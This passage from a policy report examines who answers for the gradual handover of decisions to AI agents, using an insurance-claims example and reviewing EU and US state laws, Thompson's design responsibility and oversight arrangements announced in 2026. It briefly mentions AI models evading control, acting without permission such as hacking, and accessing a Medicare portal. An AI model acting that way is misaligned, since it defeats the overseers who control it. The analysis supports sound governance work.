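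Most steps in the insurance case would not trigger Article 25. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling household claims. Even if it did, an insurer that drops its second check has changed its staffing without modifying the system. A handler who switches on a setting that the provider planned for has probably not modified the system substantially either. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes the related point that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines.

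Articles 51 and 55 of the EU AI Act come closer to covering the overall handover. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines broadly enough to include foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the capabilities that qualify it for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate models individually, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* lists the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use among the criteria. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks across the EU, including risks from the model's use. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

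On a generous reading, a provider whose model settles claims for half of a country's insurers would have to ask whether people there are losing the ability to assess claims. But a systemic risk has to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and settling small claims may not need such capabilities. The provider also assesses only its own model. If five companies' models each settled a fifth of the claims, each company could truthfully report that insurers would switch to the other four if it withdrew, and that people would read no more claims than before. All five companies could therefore accurately report no serious risk from their own models, although together the models settle every claim. The Commission could compare the reports, but Article 55 doesn't require it to.

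Companies that build on another company's AI model may have no duty to look for systemic risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model doesn't automatically take on the provider's duties. A company that adapts a model to read insurance claims usually wouldn't take them on either.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with harm that has already happened. It applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because the companies have to divide the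 cost among themselves afterward.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. If an agent wrongly refused a customer's insurance claim, she would normally have to sue the insurer under her contract. The overall handover may not involve a defective product, since every agent could work as its maker promised.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue whoever was at fault for harm involving AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The withdrawal matters for individual victims, but a claimant would still have had to show a particular fault and damage she had suffered, so the directive would not have covered the overall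 handover of authority either.

### American state law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code that removes one defense. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator would have made a similar argument.

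The new section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, doesn't affect other defenses. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of others. A company therefore can't blame the machine for the harm, though it can argue that another company was at fault. If a customer sued over a burst pipe, the developer and the insurer could each blame the other, and the court would have to divide the fault between them, but only for that customer's loss.

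New York's RAISE Act regulates companies directly. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, and regularly send a new state office their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

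The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains all four of Bovens's parts, but the conduct it covers is a company's management of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". If AI agents wrongly refused two million claims of $600 each, customers would lose $1.2 billion, but no single refusal would come near the threshold. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, so a lack of oversight doesn't count by itself. The Act also expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

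It is promising that the new office belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's insurers and many of its banks. One department will deal with both the companies that build the most capable models and some of the companies that hand decisions to those models. From 2028, the office must also write an annual report, which may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models. It could use the report to discuss how much authority insurers have handed over, though the Act does not require this.

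Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Unlike a reader of published documents, an auditor can see the unredacted versions and question the company about them.

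The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, has the auditor report on the company's compliance and internal controls. It uses the same single-incident definition as New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law's definitions closely follow those of New York and California. A developer could therefore receive a perfect audit even if its customers stopped reading any of its agents' decisions that year.

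| Rule | What it assesses | Applies from | Does it reach the combined effect of lawful steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | One high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | One general-purpose model | August 2025 | Partly: effects on society, but one model at a time |
| Product Liability Directive | One defective product | December 2026 | No |
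| AI Liability Directive | One claim that someone was at fault | Withdrawn | No |
| California's AB 316 | One use of AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | One company's management of catastrophic risk | January 2027 | No: it requires a single incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with an outside audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | No: it requires a single incident |

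Rules about single steps can still limit the overall handover of authority to AI, just as a speed limit applies to each car but makes the whole road safer. From December 2027, the AI Act will require human oversight of systems in high-risk uses such as deciding benefit applications. If overseers examined the decisions and reversed bad ones, AI systems would have limited real authority in those areas, however many offices used them. But an office can formally comply while its staff accept everything the AI proposes, and the Act's definition of high-risk leaves out much of the handover.

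### Who controls the system and who takes the blame

The insurance case so far is simpler than most real ones because a single developer supplied the agent. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes companies that provide a foundation model from those that fine-tune it, those that integrate it into a product and those that deploy it. The insurer's agent might run on one company's model, which a second company has trained further on insurance documents and a third has built into claims software.

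In a 2023 paper, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that the outcome of such arrangements depends on all the companies working together, so no single company's part explains it. Each company can also see only a limited distance along the chain. It knows its own suppliers and customers but often not theirs, and it can't tell who is doing what beyond that. They call this limit an accountability horizon (Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem has the same name but concerns something else).

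It is just as hard to tell who controls these systems. Customers usually rent them as online services, on terms they can't negotiate, and the supplier can change the service while they are using it. If the model company releases an update that makes the agent more likely to refuse doubtful claims, the insurer's policy has in effect changed, though no one at the insurer decided to change it. The insurer has formal authority over its policy but may learn of the change only from its refusal figures.

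A company whose model runs inside hundreds of products, however, can see much more of the handover than any customer can, even if it doesn't know what happens to each answer. Cobbe and her co-authors emphasize that a few large companies dominate the supply of these services. That concentration is worrying in other ways, but a forum could learn a lot about the overall handover from a small number of companies.

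When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organizations behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Discussion of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the automation had abruptly returned control to a crew with little practice flying by hand in those conditions.

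If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the record will lead to the handler, because she keeps formal authority over small claims, however little time her target left her to read them. Thompson worried about inquiries that stop with the people at the top, but an inquiry here could stop with the handler, and it would then not cover the second check, the exemption or the default.

Legal requirements for human oversight could put more people in the handler's position. The AI Act partly guards against this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For the handler, that protection depends on whether an investigator looks at her workload as well as her name on the form.

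### Why a gradual handover may never lead to an inquiry

Two cases from 2026 show how accountability works when there is an incident. In one, OpenAI faced an Australian parliamentary hearing over its AI systems' access to an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The actor was one company, the forum was a parliamentary body, and the conduct concerned one portal. Bovens's definition doesn't require the forum to be the actor's employer or customer, and Parliament was neither. Having to explain itself in public is already a consequence for a company, and legislators can pass new laws after a hearing.

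The other case concerned misconfigured tests and involved several AI companies and Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems. Who should answer to whom is less clear in this case. A testing firm answers by contract to the AI company that hired it. The AI company answers for its model, and perhaps for its choice of tester. An outside organization affected by the test has no contract with either of them, so it has to rely on the courts, the authorities or the press to make them explain. Each company may also be able to say truthfully that the other controlled some part of the test.

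Even so, an investigator of the second case can look at how the test was configured and at the limited number of people who could have set it up differently. An incident also tends to leave someone with a reason to complain. The Medicare hearing could proceed without a theory of the overall handover because there was a specific portal and a company to ask about it.

A gradual handover may provide none of this, and can even make incidents rarer. Suppose a country's insurers decide 300,000 small claims a year, and human handlers get 3% wrong while AI agents get 1% wrong. If the agents take over another fifth of the claims each year, wrong decisions fall by 1,200 a year, from 9,000 to 3,000 after five years. A regulator who watches the complaints will see steady improvement and find no reason in the figures to investigate, even though by the fifth year no person decides any of the claims.

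Some forums require reports even when nothing has gone wrong. Companies file accounts every year, and the risk assessments in New York and the audits in Illinois will also be routine. But routine reports cover what the law requires, and those in New York and Illinois will concern catastrophic risk at one developer. Bovens notes that people adjust their behavior when they expect a forum to judge it. An insurer that expects no questions about its part in the overall handover has little reason even to record which checks it dropped.

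Suppose that in the tenth year a faulty update makes insurers' systems refuse every storm claim in the country over one weekend. An inquiry would follow, and like the one into the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, it might examine the companies as well as their staff. Investigators might ask why no insurer had anyone reading claims. They would then have to look for memos from ten years earlier, which no law had required anyone to keep, and for the people who wrote them.

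## Assigning responsibility for the whole in advance

Those memos would exist if it had been somebody's job to ask for them ten years earlier. Thompson's later work on design responsibility (responsibility for the structure in which everyone else decides) explains how to create such a job.

### How design responsibility works

One way to apply the idea would be to look for whoever designed the defective structure. Thompson warns that this search runs into the problem of many hands again. A structure usually results from many decisions over a long time, along with many failures to decide. Some of the designers have left. Others knew about a defect but lacked the power to fix it, or had the power but didn't know. Thompson therefore studies past failures mainly to prevent new ones, in four steps:

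1. Investigate both the structure and the individual acts, so as to tell their effects apart.
2. Name particular people as overseers, with a duty to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes.
3. Make the overseers independent and knowledgeable.
4. Hold them to account if they fail to monitor the structure or to act on what they find.

In the insurance case, suppose an investigator finds that nobody reads small claims. If the handler ignored a clear instruction to read them, the insurer has a problem with one employee. If nobody told her that the second check had ended, replacing her won't fix the problem, because the next handler will find the same setting. The investigator doesn't have to publish names, but she has to know who decided what and which alternatives each person realistically had.

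The insurer might appoint as overseer a manager who must approve the removal of any check, after listing the remaining checks and who relies on them. She would have noticed that the claims director was relying on a single reader. If she had approved the change without looking, we would know whom to blame, even though the unread claims would still result from several people's acts. Thompson wants new offices for this work, because adding responsibilities to existing jobs isn't enough. He admits the irony of answering the problem of many hands by creating more hands, but the new ones would have more precisely defined duties.

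Requiring overseers to be independent and knowledgeable is meant to remove the two excuses that Thompson examines in individuals. An overseer who depends on the people she oversees can plead pressure, and one who knows little about them can plead ignorance. The two requirements conflict because the most useful knowledge of an organization tends to come from years spent inside it and from friends who still work there. "Knowing more may require depending more," Thompson writes, and he treats this as a tension that designers have to manage.

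### What three disasters showed

Thompson tests the idea on three official inquiries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a bipartisan commission, which published its report in 2004. The members chose not to blame individuals because, as one co-chair later explained, a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this choice weakened their recommendations. The members blamed a "failure of imagination", for example, and a designer cannot tell from that which office to change.

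Thompson discusses Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, who had less access to the president and other senior officials under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. Perhaps senior officials neglected his warnings, or perhaps his office had lost the standing it needed to be heard. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. The 9/11 Commission also recommended a national intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordinating the agencies. The post was created, but according to Thompson the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. Anyone in that position can be blamed for a failure they lacked the power to prevent.

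The inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill went better. The explosion in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed seven commissioners, mostly experts, and Thompson considers them independent and knowledgeable. They traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three companies. The spill response plan included measures to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf of Mexico, and the workers on the rig hadn't known who was in charge when it exploded.

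The commissioners also faulted the structure of the government, in which several agencies shared the oversight of drilling and none had overall authority. The most important agency had to promote drilling as well as regulate it. Some of its officials were looking for jobs in the industry, but Thompson thinks promotion would have overshadowed safety even without corruption. The government later split the agency into three.

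Even so, most people who understand drilling come from the industry and share its outlook. Thompson therefore wants a second body with a different perspective, such as a citizens' advisory council, which would neither supervise the expert regulator nor answer to it. He calls this horizontal. Alaska got such a council after the Exxon Valdez spill, but Congress didn't require one elsewhere.

The third inquiry, into the financial crisis that began in 2007, split along party lines. The majority named so many culprits that the minority objected, "When everything is important, nothing is". Thompson concentrates on the rating agencies, which gave their highest ratings to very risky securities. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave honest ratings would have lost clients. Rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before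 the collapse.

The Senate adopted an amendment under which an independent board would assign a rating agency to each new security. Banks would still pay for ratings, but they could no longer shop for a favorable one. Thompson calls this vertical oversight, because the board stands above the agencies. The board would judge how well the agencies performed but would not rate securities itself. This difference in tasks avoids the usual question of who oversees the overseers. Congress dropped the amendment from the final law.

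These cases support Thompson's diagnosis better than his remedy. He offers them as illustrations, and two of the remedies he discusses most favorably, the citizens' council for the Gulf and the ratings board, were never created. We therefore can't tell how well they would have worked. A disaster also made each inquiry politically possible, and a gradual handover may not produce a disaster.

### Three institutions in charge of a sum

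Thompson's overseers watch one organization or one industry. The overall handover has no such boundary, but some institutions already have charge of a total to which many separate parties contribute. Nobody created them with AI in mind, so the comparison here is this report's own. Thompson's requirements suggest three questions to ask about each of them:

- Can the holder of the responsibility see the total?
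- Can the holder refuse it or reverse it?
- Must the holder answer to someone?

A person assigned responsibility for the overall handover can plead ignorance if they can't see how much authority AI has in total. If they can't refuse that total, they take the blame for something they couldn't stop. If they don't have to answer to anyone, they have power without responsibility for how they use it.

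**Financial risk.** Before 2008, each American financial regulator oversaw its own banks, insurers or markets, and none was responsible for the risk that these created together. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave that responsibility to the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and most of its ten voting members head financial regulators. It has access to a lot of information because a research office can demand data from financial companies.

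The council's power to refuse is weaker. It can recommend stricter rules to a regulator, which must adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. It can also put a large nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014. MetLife, one of the four, persuaded a court to reverse the council's decision in 2016, and the council had released the other three by late 2018.

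The council's accountability is more impressive. Each year, every voting member must sign a statement to Congress that the government and the industry are taking all reasonable steps to keep the financial system stable, or explain what more they should do. A member who has signed can't easily blame the others after a crash. A similar council for AI could bring together the regulators of insurance, banking, medicine and public benefits. Each member could sign a statement on whether people in that field were still able to take decisions back from AI. But every member of such a council would also have another agency to run, the arrangement Thompson warns against.

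**Transfers of power to the EU.** On June 30, 2009, the German Constitutional Court ruled on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. The treaty let governments make some later changes, such as giving up a national veto, without negotiating a new treaty. For some of these changes, national parliaments had six months to object, and their silence counted as consent. The court accepted the treaty but held that silence wasn't enough. Germany's representative could agree to such changes only after parliament had approved them, which in the most important cases required a law. The court called parliament's task *Integrationsverantwortung*, or responsibility for integration.

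This responsibility continues after parliament has voted. In 2020, the court held that the German government and parliament had failed to meet it by not challenging the European Central Bank over a large program of bond purchases. Citizens could bring these cases because, in the court's view, a vote loses its value if the elected parliament has given away its powers. So the German parliament can see the change, can refuse it, and must answer to both voters and a court. Reversing a transfer is much harder, because it requires the agreement of other countries or a decision to leave the EU.

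The principle that silence isn't consent would suit the overall handover well, but it is hard to apply. A treaty change is a legal act that someone has to sign, whereas when a claims handler switches on a setting, parliament has nothing to approve. A country that wanted parliament to answer for the handover would first have to create an occasion for parliament to vote.

**Cumulative environmental impact.** The US Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations came closest to describing the problem. Before approving a project, a federal agency had to consider its impact combined with the impacts of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. Such actions could be, in the regulations' words, "individually minor but collectively significant". Before approving a new oil well, for example, an agency had to take account of the wells that others had already drilled.

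The agency could then approve the well anyway, because the statute requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to prevent it. Opponents could sue over an inadequate study, but no one was responsible for the total harm. Each agency worked out the total again for its own project and could often truthfully report that the project added very little.

The requirement also proved easy to remove. The first Trump administration dropped it in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, the council announced that it was rescinding all these regulations, effective in April. In May, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency approving a proposed railway in Utah didn't have to study the separate oil wells and refineries the line would serve. The court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far such studies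 should reach. Several agencies then left cumulative effects out of their new procedures.

Defenders of these changes reasonably complained about delay, since a full environmental study took about four and a half years on average. A similar duty at every step of the handover would be absurd, because the handler would need a report on the national insurance market before changing a setting. It would make more sense for one body to study a whole field every year or two, and for a statute to impose that duty, since an administration can't rescind a statute by itself.

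### Registers, ceilings and expiry dates

A public register of decisions delegated to AI would help someone see how much authority has been handed over in total. The US Air Force offers a small example. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that Air Force Materiel Command will spend roughly six months cataloging its data and AI uses, and must log every use of AI in a registry called CLARA.

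A list of uses would show how far a handover extends but not how much human review remains. In the insurance case, the entry could remain "human approval required" until the day the handler switched on her setting, although she had stopped reading the proposals long before. A better register would record who still reads the decisions and how many mistakes they catch. Regulators could measure this by planting errors, as airport security services already do when they add images of weapons to X-ray pictures to test whether screeners are looking. If a regulator planted 100 wrong proposals in a handler's queue and she caught 20, the regulator would learn far more than it could from the rate at which she overrules the agent.

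A register's omissions can matter more than its contents. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Smith, 2022) describes simulations that defense consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence which weapons the military buys. The simulations include no civilians, so they make no provision for preventing civilian casualties. A register that recorded speed and accuracy but not how many people could still assess a claim would have a similar defect. Registers would also burden small organizations, so a village clinic that has automated its appointment book could reasonably be exempt.

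Unlike a register, a ceiling gives someone the power to refuse, because it requires a new decision when the total reaches a certain level. Suppose a regulator rules that a country's fifty insurers may together leave at most half of its small claims without an effective human reader. Somebody has to divide that half among the insurers. Letting the fastest companies take it all would reward them for rushing, so the regulator might give each insurer an equal proportion or sell permits.

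Each proposal to raise the ceiling should describe what people could do before the handover began and can no longer do. Otherwise, whoever makes the fresh decision may repeat the self-torturer's mistake of comparing each step only with the one before it.

A permission that expires will end if everyone forgets about it, whereas a permanent one will continue. The length of the permission also matters a great deal. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers, a fifth of those remaining leave every year, and it doesn't replace them. It has about 33 left after five years and about 11 after ten. If it needs 30 to rebuild a human service, a regulator that reviews the permission after five years still has a choice, but one that waits ten years can only renew it.

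If fifty insurers' permissions expire on different days, the regulator faces fifty small decisions that each look harmless. A shared expiry date would let it consider the total across the industry and accept or refuse it in one decision. The regulator would still need enough time to think, because an official with four hundred renewals due on Friday will probably treat them as the handler treated her claims.

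Any office with the power to refuse could also abuse it. A government could threaten to suspend the AI systems of a company that criticized it, or spare those of a company that gave it money. The fifth party in the college example was not a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, but its power to block a handover would still be dangerous if a single office held it and the handovers together covered most of a country's work.

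It would probably be safer to separate monitoring from the power to refuse. An independent office could keep the register and order a temporary pause, say for 90 days, after which parliament would have to vote. The office couldn't stop anything permanently, but the required vote would prevent members of parliament from claiming that nobody had told them. This would still depend on parliament paying attention, but voters could at least find out how each member voted.

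### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Instead of waiting for such an office, someone might volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons under her command may do. Kiener (2022) argues in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?* that this can't work, because blame implies fault. If the commander is at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she volunteered. If she isn't, volunteering can't make blame appropriate, just as declaring herself hateful wouldn't make it fitting to hate her.

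Kiener thinks strict liability doesn't fix the proposal either. If the commander is free to decline liability, the responsibility gap may remain. If she has to accept it as part of her job, she risks the stigma of a war crime that she could neither foresee nor prevent. The same objection applies to appointing one official to take the blame for the overall handover. Without the power to see the handover and refuse it, that official would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

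According to Kiener, the responsibility people can take on voluntarily is answerability, an obligation to explain to those harmed what happened. It may bring further obligations, such as apologizing or taking precautions. Kiener's argument starts from promises. A promise gives the recipient some control over what someone else must do, and people have an interest in such control. People harmed by an AI system similarly have an interest in being *owed* an explanation, and in being able to insist on it or let it go. If nobody already owes them one, someone who volunteers can meet that interest, even after the harm has happened.

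Kiener adds that only people involved in developing or using the system can take answerability for it. An offer from a stranger would be meaningless to the victims and might draw attention away from someone better placed to answer. A claims director could therefore make herself answerable for her company's unread claims, and the head of a company whose model runs inside hundreds of products could answer for much more. But nobody was involved in the whole handover, so nobody can volunteer to answer for all of it. An official can answer for the whole only if that duty is part of her office.

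Several people could answer jointly for the whole handover. *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* describes a proposal by Lang and colleagues that the main stakeholders in healthcare share answerability for harm that medical AI causes. This could help a patient, who needs only one of them to respond. But a handover has millions of parties, and each can wait for another to respond first. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the difficulty with AI is better seen as an abundance of responsibility than as a gap. If that's right, we still need a rule about who must answer for what.

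Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even if they don't deserve blame. When a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologize and help clean up, though they did nothing wrong. Goetze explains this through *moral entanglement*, which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and the behavior of someone or something else begins. Computing professionals are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and the goals and decide when training has succeeded. Their professional role also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm.

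Entanglement comes in degrees, and weak entanglement gives people a reason to take responsibility but does not oblige them to. The product manager who approved the agent's automatic mode is strongly entangled with what the agent does in that mode, but hardly entangled with a hospital's decision to stop checking scans that another company's system has read. Goetze's account therefore gives developers a duty to repair and explain what their own systems do, but it makes nobody responsible for the overall handover. It may still help indirectly, since people who expect to have to explain a system will probably keep better records of it.

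Smith instead asks institutions to *assign* responsibility fairly. One party might have to compensate victims, while another suffers damage to her career and a third faces criminal charges. To find a fair division, Smith suggests imagining that we choose the rules without knowing which position in the system we will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a young lieutenant wouldn't accept rules that protected generals and weapons manufacturers at her expense. She wouldn't exempt lieutenants completely either, because she might turn out to be a general who had to answer for what they did.

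If we didn't know whether we would be the claims handler, the head of an AI company or the official in charge of the overall handover, we would probably want the official's responsibility to match her powers. She would answer for failing to look and for failing to refuse what she could have refused, but not for every bad decision an insurer's AI agent made.

### The oversight arrangements of 2026

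By December 2026, several arrangements had put someone in charge of some part of AI oversight. None covers the overall handover:

| Arrangement | Can it see the total? | Can it refuse or reverse it? | Must it answer to someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, each company examines its own models | Only a company's own part | To a committee of the company's board |
| Super Intelligence Force | Perhaps, if others give it the data | It has no stated power to | To the president and his chief of staff |
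| Embedded outside evaluators | One company's part, in detail | No | Depends on the terms of access |
| California's validation of AI auditors | No | No | Under state law |
| US–China dialogue | Only what each side shares | Only if both governments agree | Each side to its own government |

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page accord on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees them. The accord is voluntary and suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". In early December, company representatives met government officials to discuss next steps. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports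 that the companies promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The White House said the committees would meet by January 31, 2027, to assess compliance.

These layers cover actions a company's models might take without permission, such as hacking, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology. An auditor would have nothing to report about an insurer whose agent settles every claim as instructed. Crowell & Moring also note that far more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and that it is not yet clear whether deployers will adopt the accord. Most steps in the overall handover happen at the companies that deploy the models.

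The accord also recreates the conflict of interest that Thompson found at the rating agencies if each company chooses and pays its own auditor. According to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it won't stop a company from looking for a lenient one. A board that assigned auditors to companies, as the Senate once proposed for rating agencies, would address this conflict. The board could also tell auditors to ask how many decisions customers have stopped reviewing.

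On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. ("Super intelligence" is now his administration's official term for AI.) Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it. As director of national intelligence, Clayton holds the post that the September 11 commission recommended, which Thompson describes as having had personal responsibility without enough authority. The new job may have the same problem. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that Trump's announcement did not indicate what authority the group would have, and that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

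The Force also resembles the agency that both promoted and regulated oil drilling. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump's instruction to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He also expects the Force to protect Americans' interests. An official who found that the country was handing over too many decisions would have to report this to a president who wants faster adoption and has called warnings about AI a hoax. Like the members of the financial council, Clayton and the three officials who lead the Force with him all have other demanding jobs.

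Still, the Force could end up examining the handover as a whole. It has 120 days, until around February 1, 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as companies, so it could hear the different perspective that Thompson wanted from a citizens' council. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance as a precedent because regulators there worked out risk models with the industry. Such models could help the Force see more, but Thompson's account of drilling suggests that the industry would also influence what the Force's officials look for.

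The report could usefully count the federal government's own steps. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order to expand a website on which an AI chatbot helps people find federal services. Under the order, each agency keeps its "adjudicatory authority", meaning its right to decide cases, so formal authority stays with the agencies. Real authority could still move to the chatbot if officials come to rely on the chatbot's answers to them or their applicants.

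The government is creating more offices anyway. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate task force at the Department of Justice, which became public in November. Its duties include coordinating prosecutions, protecting American AI from foreign misuse and acting as the department's contact with the Force. These tasks are clear, but they don't include monitoring the overall handover of authority to AI. Thompson's remedy of creating more hands works only if one of them has that job.

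Embedded outside evaluators would know more about a company than any official in Washington. But Thompson's problem of dependence would be acute for them, because they would learn about the company by working inside it, and it could withdraw their access. METR has already had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of the evidence it found most informative. A law that guaranteed access and let evaluators report confidentially to a public body would make them more independent. They would still study only the developer, so someone else would have to examine its customers.

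No national office has authority abroad. Even the German court that ruled on the European Central Bank's purchases could give orders only to German institutions. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks could help each side learn what the other is doing, but any agreement would depend on both governments.

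International competition is less of an obstacle to governing the overall handover than to slowing AI development. If one country slows the training of models, companies elsewhere can continue. But most of the authority people are handing over is over other people in a particular place. An insurer may run its agent on a foreign company's model, yet it needs a local license to sell policies, and a national regulator can make keeping human readers a condition of that license. Such a rule may raise the insurer's costs, and the government may worry about falling behind its rivals, but a public benefit office can't move abroad to avoid a rule about who reads its decisions.
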